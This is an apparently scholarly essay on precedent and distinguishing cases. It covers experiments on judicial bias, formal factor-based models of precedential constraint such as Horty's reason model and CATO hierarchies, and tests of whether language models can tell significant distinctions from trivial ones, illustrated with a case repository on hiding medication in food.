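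The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin doubt that comparisons like these constrain anyone. They think a judge either follows a rule that somebody laid down or decides afresh what would be best, and that talk of comparing cases hides the fact that the judge is doing the second. Their doubt is most persuasive when the judge disagrees with the precedent. The verdict in Case A implies that the father's need for the tablet outweighed the wrong of deceiving him, but doesn't show by how much. If the margin was tiny, even the fact that the carer is paid might change the outcome in Case B, and if it was huge, even the written refusal might not. Our curator thinks the need never outweighed the deception, so she has to imagine a margin, and if she wants to refuse the carer she will probably imagine a small one.

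This is a serious problem for judging *how much* weight a difference needs, but less of one for differences with no weight at all, since soup wouldn't change the outcome however small the margin was. Lamond's condition can therefore exclude the worst distinctions, provided that somebody is willing to challenge a curator who claims that soup is relevant.

Another reply is that trained people don't treat every logical possibility as a real option. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* argues that seeing two cases as similar depends on the knowledge and training of the person comparing them, and so is more than a mask for making new law. A lawyer who knows about negligence sees the coffee urn as similar to a defective car before constructing any argument. Llewellyn himself later listed, in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), fourteen "steadying factors" that make appeal courts more predictable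 than their doctrines would suggest. They include legal training, argument by opposing lawyers, decisions by a group and the duty to publish an opinion. Most of them belong to the court as an institution, so somebody who borrows only the method of precedent doesn't get them.

### Experiments on perceived similarity and sympathy

The realists also accused judges of rationalizing. As Bloustein notes, they held that the logical form of an opinion was a facade covering the true reasons for the decision. Analyzing rules cannot settle whether this is true, because a judge with a bad motive can still find a sound distinction. Experiments can help, because researchers can change one thing about a case and see whether the decisions change.

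In *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (2007), Braman and Nelson studied how people judge whether an old case resembles a new one. They ran one experiment with undergraduates and another with undergraduates and law students. Participants read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination dispute and an earlier case cited as precedent. They were more likely to find the earlier case analogous if its outcome supported the policy they favoured in the new dispute. As Braman and Nelson had predicted, the bias was clearest when the cases were moderately similar. This makes sense, because it is hard to deny that nearly identical cases are alike or to insist that unrelated ones are. Legal training did not seem to reduce the bias.

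The participants may have been sincere. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, describes how people reason from ambiguous evidence to a provisional conclusion and then from the conclusion back to the evidence, adjusting both until they fit together. This helps people decide when their knowledge is incomplete, but it can make them partisan while they believe they are impartial. A curator who wants to keep two verdicts may sincerely come to see the cases as less alike than they first seemed.

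In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 32 US federal judges to imagine themselves on the appeals bench of the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Each judge had 55 minutes to uphold or reverse a general's conviction for aiding and abetting war crimes. In the case, described in the experiment's *Online Appendix*, the general had organized supplies of ammunition and fuel for an allied army, knowing that it was committing grave crimes against civilians. The only legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution accepted that he had to go free if it did.

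The researchers randomly varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received *Šainović*, which rejected the requirement of specific direction, and others received *Vasiljević*, which mentioned the requirement while discussing another form of liability. The general was either Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a nationalist party, or Horvat, a Croat who later joined a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers expressed his deep regret at the bloodshed. Neither man's later career bears on whether he was guilty.

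The researchers wrote the lawyers' briefs, which use both of Llewellyn's doctrines. In the briefs for judges who received *Vasiljević*, the defence claimed that this decision had removed all doubt, and the prosecution complained that the defence had quoted it out of context. In the briefs for judges who received *Šainović*, the prosecution claimed that the decision had removed all doubt. The defence answered that the question hadn't affected the outcome in *Šainović*, and that the facts were completely different anyway. The man convicted there had helped soldiers of his own army and had been at the scene, while this general had helped a separate army from a distance. These differences deserve an answer, because it is easier to infer that somebody was helping with a crime if he was at the scene.

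The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. Law professors whom the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics.

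This is good evidence that the written reasons left something out, but not that they were bad. Judges at the real tribunal had disagreed about specific direction, so there was a respectable argument for either result. A judge who freed Horvat may have justified the decision well, but that justification can't explain why judges treated Vuković more harshly. In the terms used for the medication cases, the process was faulty, but the cited ground may have been sound.

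The study was also small, with only about eight judges for each combination of general and precedent, and the researchers called the precedent weak. One version of the prosecution's brief mistakenly stated that *Šainović* had "required" specific direction, when that decision had rejected the requirement. The researchers concluded from the judges' written reasons that the error misled nobody.

Braman and Nelson's result also needs caution because students may be poor substitutes for judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools, using the same case. The students' decisions followed the law and not their sympathies, the opposite of the result for the judges. The language model GPT-4o decided as the students did when Posner and Saran (2025),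 in *Judge AI*, gave it a version of the task.

### Later experiments with judges

*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extends the experiment to other countries, reporting results for 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent for acquittal. It was a disguised version of the tribunal's decision in the real case behind the experiment, so its facts were identical to those of the case the judges had to decide.

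Judges given the strong precedent for acquittal upheld the conviction 6 percentage points less often than judges given the precedent for conviction, and those given the weak precedent for acquittal did so 5 points less often. The gap between the two defendants was 9 points. The p-values, which give the probability of a gap at least this large if the precedent or defendant had no effect, were 0.16, 0.19 and 0.06, all above the usual threshold of 0.05.

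Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent did not have a much larger effect than irrelevant sympathies, but their data are compatible with a wide range of effects. Their odds ratio compares the odds of upholding the conviction under the precedent for conviction with the odds under the strong precedent for acquittal. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 4.0, which includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a large one (a ratio of 4).

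The evidence that sympathy had an effect also became weaker. The American judges are about a tenth of the sample. If the gap between the defendants was still about 45 points among them, they account for roughly half of the overall 9-point gap, and the average gap in the other six countries was only about 5 points.

China was an exception. Its Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small official set of Guiding Cases. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2019) found that 60% of judges reversed the conviction when they received the strong precedent for acquittal, against 14% and 18% with the other two precedents. Only 29% of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. The strong precedent influenced these judges even though most didn't cite it, which is the reverse of the realists' suspicion that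 judges cite precedents that hadn't influenced them. One positive result among several countries could be a fluke, especially as every Indian judge who received the same strong precedent upheld the conviction. But the result fits the Chinese rules, which give judges a reason not to mention precedent.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no evidence that sympathy affected judges' decisions in a more ordinary case. In their preregistered study, 61 US federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a dispute about a car accident. Evidence that the law affected their decisions was weak at best. The sample was about twice as large as the one that produced the 45% gap, so the earlier figure is probably a poor guide to how judges behave in general. A repentant general may also arouse stronger feelings than a party to a car accident.

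The best evidence against the realists comes from *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), which compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public. Both groups were polarized over issues such as climate change and marijuana legalization, but according to Engel, personal attitudes affected only the public's answers. Professional training and experience may therefore protect judges from political bias, even if law students don't yet have enough of either to benefit.

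In experiments with serving Chinese judges, Liu and Li (2019, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*) confirmed that facts outside the law could influence decisions, and then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalize the biased result. A biased decision can therefore come with competent legal reasons. If so, the quality of a stated reason is weak evidence that the reason produced the decision.

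The realists were right about that much. Their broader suspicion, that judges' sympathies or politics usually decide the case, has much less support and is hard to reconcile with how Kahan's judges behaved. The experiments also provide little evidence of how often judges draw spurious distinctions, because they measured whether a precedent changed the result, not whether the judges' distinctions were sound.

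### A curator has no opposing counsel

Curators have one advantage over judges, which is that they can usually change a verdict. Llewellyn's courts confined precedents to their facts because they thought it improper to admit an error, and lower courts distinguish precedents because they can't overrule them. A curator may feel that she has no right to change a verdict produced by a panel of experts or a public vote. But if she limits a panel's verdict to yoghurt, she still overrides the panel, and its members are less likely to notice.

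In other respects curators are worse off, because they lack most of the institutions that restrain a judge. For example, no opposing lawyer argues for the next family that wants to use soup. Engel describes a 1972 experiment in which researchers biased participants against one party and then had them play judges. The participants showed less bias when the two sides presented competing cases than under an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge leads the inquiry.

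A curator whose job is to remove clashes may also start to think like an advocate. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions were substantially biased towards their own side, and an attempt to correct the bias did not remove it. A curator who sets out to preserve both verdicts is in much the same position as these students, except that nobody argues the other side.

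Spamann and colleagues accept that precedent sometimes binds very firmly. After the US Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), every American court followed the decision. Lower courts faced reversal if they refused, and everyone understood what the decision stood for. But *Obergefell* cited more than 100 precedents, none of them directly on point, and the researchers suspect that such precedents have little effect on decisions. A repository of short cases without stated reasons is closer to this second situation, because no appeal court can reverse its curator's distinctions and people may disagree about what Case A stands for.

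Some protections are easy to copy. According to Engel, panels in one experiment made fewer errors than individual judges, and simply counting the members' votes was enough to get this benefit. Three curators who voted separately on whether soup matters would probably not adopt the soup rule.

Writing reasons also helps if judges do it before deciding a case. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that Chinese judges who were required to do this were significantly less affected by a biasing stimulus than judges who went straight to the decision. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, but having someone else write the reasons, as judges do when their clerks draft opinions, reinforced the bias.

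A curator who decides to keep both verdicts and then asks a language model to explain the difference is delegating in the same way. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen that follows this order. The judges make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the draft. They can reject a bad argument when they revise, but they read it after choosing the result it supports, and the model was never asked to decide whether that result was right.

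Writing out reasons can also make people more attached to a rule. Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments on cases in which the formal legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, they found that judges who justify their decisions in writing tend to follow the formal rules more closely and rely less on fairness. In a repository, this is an improvement only if the rules are good. Once the soup rule is in the repository, a reviewer who has to explain every verdict may apply it more faithfully than one who doesn't, and so refuse the daughter with the soup.

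## How much do formal models of precedent limit distinguishing?

The philosopher John Horty turned Grant Lamond's account of precedent as a weighing of reasons into a definition exact enough for a computer to check. He and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon set out a version in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012), and Horty develops the theory at book length in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). The definition excludes some bad arguments, but the soup rule satisfies it.

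### The reason model

Horty's *reason model* describes each case by its factors. The *reason* for a decision, a simplified form of its ratio, is the set of winning-side factors that the decision rested on. A decision shows that its reason outweighed all the factors on the losing side, and Horty thinks that a group builds up a shared ranking of reasons from such decisions. This account suits a repository whose verdicts come from many people.

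Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives a definition that comes down to three steps:

1. Take a case with factors X and reason R. The case ranks a set V of factors for the winning side above a set U of factors for the losing side if V contains all of R and X contains all of U.
2. A collection of cases is inconsistent if, for some U and V, it ranks V above U and also ranks U above V.
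3. A new decision is permissible if adding it to a consistent collection leaves the collection consistent.

In Case A, two factors favour "help": the father needs the drug, and he lacks the capacity to decide about it. One favours "refuse", which is that he resists pills. (His resistance is also why anybody wants to hide the tablet, but in this model a factor has to favour one side.) If the verdict rested on both help factors together, the case gives this ranking:

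{resists pills} < {needed drug, lacks capacity}

Suppose the curator describes Case B with the same three factors. The only one that favours "refuse" is the woman's resistance, so the refusal gives the reverse ranking:

{needed drug, lacks capacity} < {resists pills}

The two verdicts now contradict each other, and a program could report the clash. If the curator adds "written refusal" to the list of factors and makes it the reason in Case B, the contradiction disappears:

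{resists pills} < {needed drug, lacks capacity} < {written refusal}

It disappears just as completely if she ignores the written refusal and adds "served in soup":

{resists pills} < {needed drug, lacks capacity} < {served in soup}

Both rankings are consistent, and the model requires only consistency. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that the reason model is equivalent to the traditional account of precedent, which sets two formal conditions on distinguishing, even though the two models look different. The soup rule meets both conditions, so it must also satisfy the reason model.

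Lamond asks whether a new fact strengthens the case against the earlier result. In the reason model, the answer depends on how somebody labelled the factor. If a curator records soup as a factor for "refuse", that label settles the question, and the model has no later step for revisiting it.

The model does restrict what the curator can say. She can't refuse the carer solely because the woman resists pills, even with the written refusal on record, because the father resisted them too and his resistance was not enough. At least one factor in her reason has to be new. Whatever she cites also binds her in later cases, whether the distinction is good or bad. If she cites soup, she must also refuse the daughter with the soup, since helping would rank need and incapacity above soup.

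A program that checks consistency can also find contradictions that a curator might miss, because two cases can contradict each other without having identical factors. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo give an example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), taken from American trade-secret law, the field that most of this research uses. In one case, a plaintiff who had taken security measures won, although competitors could reverse-engineer the product and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. In another, a plaintiff who had also taken security measures, and whose product could also be reverse-engineered, lost despite having disclosed nothing and having been deceived. The losing plaintiff had the stronger case on both points where the two differ, so at least one decision must be wrong or one description incomplete. Horty's definitions assume a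 collection without such contradictions, though other researchers have extended them to collections that contain some.

### Who writes the list of factors?

The best-known factor list belongs to CATO, a program from the 1990s that taught law students to argue with trade-secret cases. Its designers took the factors from judges' opinions. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) reports that the designers created one factor for taking security measures and another for taking none, because judges had said explicitly that taking none helped the defendant. They created no factor for keeping the secret from all outsiders, because they found no judge who had counted that as a point for the plaintiff.

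A curator who followed this practice could list soup as a factor only after somebody had refused a request and given soup as the reason. That rule would be useful, but it needs recorded reasons, which many repositories lack. It also establishes only that somebody once thought the factor mattered, so the reviewer who believed that women need more protection would get the patient's sex onto the list.

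Someone also has to decide which factors each case has. Bench-Capon and Atkinson treat this as a separate stage, before any comparison with precedents, and note that many factors are matters of degree. Their example is whether a person who lives abroad has moved their home for tax purposes. If a judge has found an absence of 18 months long enough, every absence of at least 18 months must count too. If the judge said that anything over a year was enough, the threshold is 12 months.

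"Lacks capacity" needs similar care, because the record of Case A mentions only the father's dementia. A curator who wants to avoid following Case A could leave "lacks capacity" out of her description of the woman in Case B. The precedent would then no longer apply, and she would not have to name a distinction. Earlier decisions about who has the factor can prevent this. If dementia alone counted as incapacity for the father, it must also count for the woman, or the curator must admit that it should not have counted for him.

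Missing information causes a different problem. Bench-Capon and Atkinson say that if a court's opinion doesn't mention a factor, one can safely treat it as absent, because it played no part in the decision. That is reasonable after two lawyers have argued the case, but much less so when a son sends a chatbot a short message, since he may leave out a written refusal only because he didn't think of it. Mullins notes good arguments for deciding factor by factor whether to treat unrecorded facts as false.

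### The result model, and how a curator can slip back into it

Horty also defined a *result model*, which uses only a precedent's factors and outcome, not the court's stated reason. A precedent for "help" binds in a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for "help", meaning that it has every help factor from the old case and no refuse factor that the old case lacked.

The result model and the reason model differ if the curator lists "asked by family" as a factor for "help" and, for now, leaves the soup and the written refusal off the list. In Case A the son is family, while in Case B the person asking is a paid carer. Under the result model, the carer's case for help is weaker than the son's because it lacks this factor, so the curator may refuse. Under the reason model, she must help if the decision in Case A rested on the father's need and incapacity, because both are present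 in Case B and no new factor counts against them.

The reason model therefore limits distinguishing more than the result model does, but only if someone recorded the reason for the decision. A repository that stores just verdicts or ratings supports only the result model. Bench-Capon and Atkinson warn that even with a written opinion, finding the reason takes close analysis, and readers may disagree about it.

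A later court can also narrow a precedent's recorded reason. Mullins imagines a court that finds an airline guilty of discrimination for turning away a passenger's dog. The stated reason is that the dog was an assistance animal, which outweighed the safety or hygiene risk. The dog was also on a leash or in a cage. A later court that wants to rule against the owner of an unrestrained assistance dog can reread the first decision as if it had depended on the dog being both an assistance animal and restrained. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. He proves that if courts did it to every precedent as far as the facts allowed, the reason model would impose the same constraints as the result model.

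Some legal theorists count this practice as distinguishing. Horty counts it as overruling, and Mullins calls it a constrained form of overruling, since the facts and outcome of the old case stay in place. The effect on the rankings supports Horty and Mullins. If the curator distinguishes Case A by citing the written refusal, she adds a ranking and keeps the old one, so need and incapacity still outweigh resistance. If she rereads Case A as a decision about families, she replaces the old ranking with a narrower one, in which need, incapacity and a family member's request together outweigh resistance. A program could detect this by comparing the rankings before and after a change and reporting any that have disappeared, even if the curator says she is only distinguishing.

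Other cases can make narrowing harder. Suppose a second court gives the same reason for ruling in favor of the owner of an assistance dog, but this dog is unleashed and has its own ticket. A later court can't narrow that decision to leashed dogs. Mullins considers a rule that a court must narrow either all related cases or none, where cases are related if they have the same reason and share at least one opposing factor. He is inclined to think that a court that breaks this rule is being unprincipled rather than breaking the law of precedent. A curator has less reason to be lenient, because checking the related cases takes her very little effort.

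### Sixty-seven million descriptions

Even when nobody narrows a precedent, it settles few new cases. CATO has 13 factors for each side, and each can be present or absent, so a case can be described in 2^26 = 67,108,864 ways. Bench-Capon (2021) concludes in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* that under the result model it is "all too easy" to escape a precedent by pointing to a distinguishing factor.

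A collection doesn't need a precedent for every description, because each precedent also settles all the cases that are stronger for the same side. Even so, a single precedent may settle only a small fraction of the possible descriptions. Take a precedent that the plaintiff won with two factors on each side. Under the result model, it settles every description that includes both of its plaintiff factors and no defendant factors other than its own two. The other 11 plaintiff factors and the two defendant factors can each be present or absent, which makes 2^11 × 2^2 = 8,192 descriptions. By coincidence, that is also one in 8,192 of the total. If the court relied on only one of the plaintiff factors, the number doubles to 16,384 under the reason model. Real cases usually have only a handful of factors, so these fractions don't give the share of actual disputes that a precedent would settle.

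When a curator adds a new factor for "refuse" to the list, the number of possible descriptions doubles. An old "help" precedent that lacks the factor settles no more of them than before, so its share is halved. With the original three factors, Case A settles two of the eight possible descriptions. Adding "served in soup" reduces its share to an eighth, and adding "written refusal" as well reduces it to a sixteenth. Every refuse factor that a curator invents to preserve one verdict therefore weakens all the "help" precedents that lack it, including those unrelated to the clash.

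A system should report when no precedent settles a case. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) connects Horty's models to programs that sort cases, and allows a third output when either verdict would be consistent with precedent. The majority vote in Case Law Grounding always returns a verdict, even in such cases.

### Comparing cases issue by issue

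Bench-Capon's remedy is to compare cases issue by issue instead of as wholes. Trade-secret law already divides a dispute into issues. The plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it was valuable and the plaintiff kept it secret. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant misappropriated it, either by improper means or by using it in breach of a confidential relationship. Each factor bears on only one or two of these issues.

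Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate the benefit with *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The distillery's side had two main points: other people could work out the recipe, and Mason had disclosed it in negotiations. Courts had answered both points in earlier cases. In *K & G*, the uniqueness of the product outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering. In *National Instruments*, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed its disclosure in negotiations.

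If one compares whole cases, neither precedent binds, because each lacks a fact that favors the distillery. *K & G* involved no disclosure in negotiations, and *National Instruments* involved no reverse engineering. If one compares the cases issue by issue, Mason must win, because *K & G* requires a finding that the recipe was valuable and *National Instruments* requires a finding that there was a confidential relationship. The real court also decided for Mason.

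Bench-Capon and Atkinson worked through six real cases in an order they chose for the purpose. The earlier decisions settled only one of the five later cases when they compared whole cases, but three when they compared them issue by issue. They also cite an older program that organized cases by issue and reached a prediction, right or wrong, in 99.5% of them, against 73.1% for a system that compared whole cases. Bench-Capon estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle every issue in trade-secret law, because no question in his scheme depends on more than five factors and so none needs more than 2^5 = 32 cases. He admits that this is optimistic, since it assumes that a factor is always clearly present or absent.

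The medication cases raise at least two issues: whether somebody else can decide for the patient, and whether the hidden tablet will do the patient any good. Suppose the assistant should help only if the answer to both is yes. Case A settles part of the first issue, because incapacity outweighed resistance in that case. On the second issue, nothing weighed against the father's need for the drug.

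Soup has nothing to do with who may decide for the patient, so it can bear only on the second issue. A curator who relies on it has to claim that soup would stop the tablet from helping the patient. A pharmacist could check that claim and would probably reject it for most tablets. The written refusal bears on the first issue, where the woman's own earlier decision counts against letting anyone else decide. Dividing the case into issues requires the curator to say which issue soup is relevant to, though it doesn't prove that soup is irrelevant.

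### How CATO decides whether a distinction is significant

CATO goes further by arranging its factors in a hierarchy. The factors are at the bottom, the broader concerns they support are above them, and the legal issues are at the top. For example, bribery and deception both support the concern that the defendant used improper means.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turn CATO's approach into exact definitions:

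- A *distinction* is a factor that makes the new case weaker than the precedent for the side that won the precedent. Either the new case lacks one of the winner's strengths, or it adds a factor for the loser.
- Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path with any weak link in it is weak.
- A factor *effectively supports* a concern if its path to the concern is strong, or if its path is weak and nothing blocks it. An opposing factor in the same case blocks a weak path if it has a strong path to the same concern.
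- One can *downplay* a missing strength if the new case has another factor on the same side that effectively supports the same concern.
- One can *emphasize* a missing strength if the new case has no such factor.
- A distinction is *significant* if one can emphasize it and cannot downplay it.

For any single concern, emphasizing and downplaying are opposites. The last definition needs both parts because a factor can support several concerns, and another factor may replace it for one but not the rest.

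Bench-Capon discusses two invented cases, *Deceived* and *Bribed*. In *Deceived*, the plaintiff took security measures but disclosed the secret to outsiders, the information was available elsewhere, and the defendant got it by deception. The plaintiff won. In *Bribed*, the plaintiff also took security measures and disclosed the secret to outsiders, but the product could be reverse-engineered and the defendant had bribed an employee.

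The defendant in *Bribed* can argue that there was no deception and that the plaintiff has a new weakness, the possibility of reverse engineering. The plaintiff can downplay both distinctions, so neither is significant. Bribery can stand in for deception because each is an improper means of getting a secret. The plaintiff in *Deceived* had a weakness similar to the new one, since the information was available elsewhere, and still won.

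Without a hierarchy, a program can also produce silly replies. In *Bribed*, it could reply that the bribe makes up for the possibility of reverse engineering. As Bench-Capon says of such replies, the two factors relate to entirely different concerns, and bribing an employee doesn't make a product any harder to take apart. CATO allows one factor to replace or cancel another only if both fall under the same concern in its hierarchy, and the reply is more persuasive the closer that concern is to the two factors.

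### A small hierarchy for Case B

The written refusal and the soup are both new factors against helping, like the reverse engineering in *Bribed*. Zhang and colleagues explain how to downplay only a missing strength, but Bench-Capon's example shows that one can treat an added weakness by looking in the precedent for a similar weakness that the winner overcame.

The curator might begin with two concerns. The first is the patient's own decision. A written refusal made while she was competent is strong evidence of it. Resisting pills is weak evidence, because a person with dementia may spit out a tablet without having decided anything. Incapacity counts strongly on the other side. The second concern is that food may spoil the tablet, and the curator lists both soup and yoghurt under it.

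Downplaying the written refusal would require a factor in Case A that could substitute for it. The only candidate is the father's resistance to pills, but its path to the relevant concern is weak and is blocked by the strong path from his incapacity. The written refusal therefore has no substitute, and the distinction is significant. The soup is easy to downplay because the father's yoghurt raised the same concern and the verdict was still "help". On this hierarchy, the definitions give the right answer about both differences.

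They also work on the carer's pay, if the curator lists "asked by family" as a help factor that supports the concern that somebody is looking after the patient's interests. A carer who has the agreement of the prescriber and the family has another factor supporting that concern, so the missing family tie isn't significant. A carer acting alone has no such factor, so the difference is significant. This roughly matches the care regulator's advice.

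Suppose the curator prefers the soup rule and makes two small changes. She marks the link from "resists pills" to the patient's own decision as strong, reasoning that a man who spits out his tablets has made his views clear. She also replaces "food may spoil the tablet" with "heat may spoil the tablet", which applies to soup but not to yoghurt.

| New factor in Case B | First hierarchy | Altered hierarchy |
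|---|---|---|
| Written refusal | Significant: nothing in Case A does the same job | Not significant: the father's resistance does the same job |
| Served in soup | Not significant: yoghurt does the same job | Significant: nothing in Case A does the same job |

Both answers have reversed, and neither change looks outrageous by itself. Many people would say that spitting out a tablet counts as refusing it, and heat might well damage some medicines. Someone who checked only whether the curator had applied the definitions correctly would find no mistake.

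The definitions catch one kind of spurious distinction, in which the two cases differ in their details but those details support the same concern. A fair hierarchy rules out the distinction between soup and yoghurt in this way, as well as the one between bribery and deception. The definitions can't catch a difference that supports a separate concern, however trivial that concern is. If a curator files the patient's sex under "women need more protection" and nothing in Case A supports that concern, the patient's sex becomes a significant distinction. Even with a fair hierarchy, somebody has to apply the rules correctly, and the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested identified all the significant distinctions in only about 11% to 34% of problems.

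### Whose hierarchy is it?

Researchers disagree about how much authority a hierarchy should have. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) gives an example in which the hierarchy changes what a precedent requires. Jo and Jack are parents who respect each other's decisions. Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she has thrown toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo lets her have ice cream and explains that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school. Then Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream.

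If the family's hierarchy treats making a bed as good behaviour at home and interrupting a teacher as bad behaviour at school, Max is in the same position as Emma, and Jack has to say yes. Without the hierarchy, Jo's decision shows only that folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and being inattentive. That implies nothing about beds or interruptions, so Jack is free to refuse. Canavotto and Horty also construct an example in which the flat list of factors requires a decision that the hierarchy leaves open.

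In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon argues that the concerns between the factors and the issues should help explain decisions but not constrain them. Issues come from statutes, leading cases or authoritative commentaries, whereas he describes factor hierarchies as "products of the analysis performed by knowledge engineers", the people who build the system. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about trade secrets. But they are interested in moral and legal reasoning more generally, including AI ethics, and think these intermediate concerns can capture the real reason for a decision, as they do for Jo.

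Both sides have a point, but Bench-Capon's worry is more serious for a case repository than for a court. In trade-secret law, the law fixes the issues at the top of the hierarchy and the engineers choose the middle. In most repositories, the curator would choose both. Jo's explanation is a good guide to what her decision means because she gave it herself when she made the decision. A curator who draws a hierarchy months later, facing two conflicting verdicts, supplies explanations that the reviewers never gave.

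For some subjects, a curator could borrow an outside framework, such as the care regulator's conditions for hiding medicine (active refusal, incapacity and need). If she used those conditions as her issues, she could count soup only as a factor in whether the medicine would still work. But nobody has published such a list for most of what people ask a chatbot.

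## Do language models tell weighty differences from trivial ones?

Nobody appears to have measured how often a language model draws spurious distinctions between the cases in a moral case repository. The nearest evidence comes from trade-secret disputes, factual questions and everyday quarrels. Most of it concerns models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer models have overtaken.

### Listing differences and weighing them

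Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the skill a curator needs. They generated pairs of invented trade-secret cases with four factors in each case, and wrote a program that worked out the right answers from their definitions. Then they gave six language models 253 problems on each of three tasks:

1. List every distinction between a new case and a precedent.
2. Decide whether a lawyer could emphasize one given distinction, and whether an opponent could downplay it.
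3. Find every significant distinction, meaning one that leaves a gap no other factor can fill.

For the second and third tasks, the prompt included CATO's whole hierarchy, the definitions and an example. The table gives the percentage of problems each model answered correctly.

| Model | Listing all distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
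| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, direct-answer version | 100% | 30% | 0% |

All six models listed the differences between cases perfectly, but they were much worse at finding the differences that matter. Curators need the least help with listing, since almost any two cases differ in some trivial way.

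In the third task, a model got credit only if its list matched the correct list exactly, so one omission counted the same as a list that was entirely wrong. Suppose a problem has four distinctions, as one of the researchers' published examples does, and a model judges each correctly 92% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all four right about 72% of the time (0.92^4). With eight distinctions, the most that two cases with four factors each can have, it would still get them all right 51% of the time. GPT-5 scored 23%, so strict scoring explains only part of its drop. Strict scoring may explain most of the drop for the reasoning version of Qwen3, since 0.79^4 is 39% and the model scored 34%. These estimates assume that the problems in the second and third tasks were equally hard, which may be false because the researchers generated them separately.

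Unclear instructions may account for some errors too. When the new case contains an extra factor, the prompt instructs the model to look for a substitute in the precedent, but in a worked example in the paper, the search is in the new case.

One of the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues report is a spurious distinction drawn by gpt-oss-120b. The defendant had won the precedent. In the new case, unlike in the precedent, the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. The model called this difference significant because it found nothing in the precedent that helped the plaintiff on the same issues. But the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which helped the plaintiff on one of those issues, and the plaintiff had still lost. The model missed this because it overlooked a single link in the hierarchy.

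The test measures only how well a model applies the hierarchy in its prompt. A model with a perfect score would still classify soup as significant if a curator gave it the altered hierarchy from the medication example, and one that scored 11% might still be able to identify soup as trivial. A curator who has a hierarchy doesn't need a language model to apply it, because the researchers' own program does so without error.

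No one seems to have rerun the test on newer models. Models have become much better at long problems with checkable answers, so 11% to 34% is probably too low for a current one.

Longer reasoning did not indicate a better answer. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern, although Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens when it was wrong. Hard problems may produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Either way, long reasoning does not give a curator grounds to trust a distinction.

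### Recognizing a factor in ordinary English

A program can compare factors only after someone has found them in the text. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, investigated whether language models represent CATO's 26 factors as they process text. They used a language model to write short passages about invented companies, and kept 6,992 that other models confirmed as expressing a particular factor. They then ran the passages through three small open models and trained a simple classifier to detect whether a factor was present from the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a passage.

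They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a passage with the factor above a passage without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best of the three layers they sampled in each model, the classifier scored at least 0.998 for every factor.

However, a program that counted only words and pairs of adjacent words was also nearly perfect, so the activations may reflect a passage's vocabulary more than its legal meaning. Zhang and Ashley suggest a harder test, with passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts. For example, somebody other than the plaintiff might have taken the security measures, or a company might have restricted access in a way that has no legal significance. In an equivalent test for Case B, the woman's sister might say that nobody should hide medicine in the woman's food. Her statement would use nearly the same words as the real refusal but would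 not be the patient's own decision.

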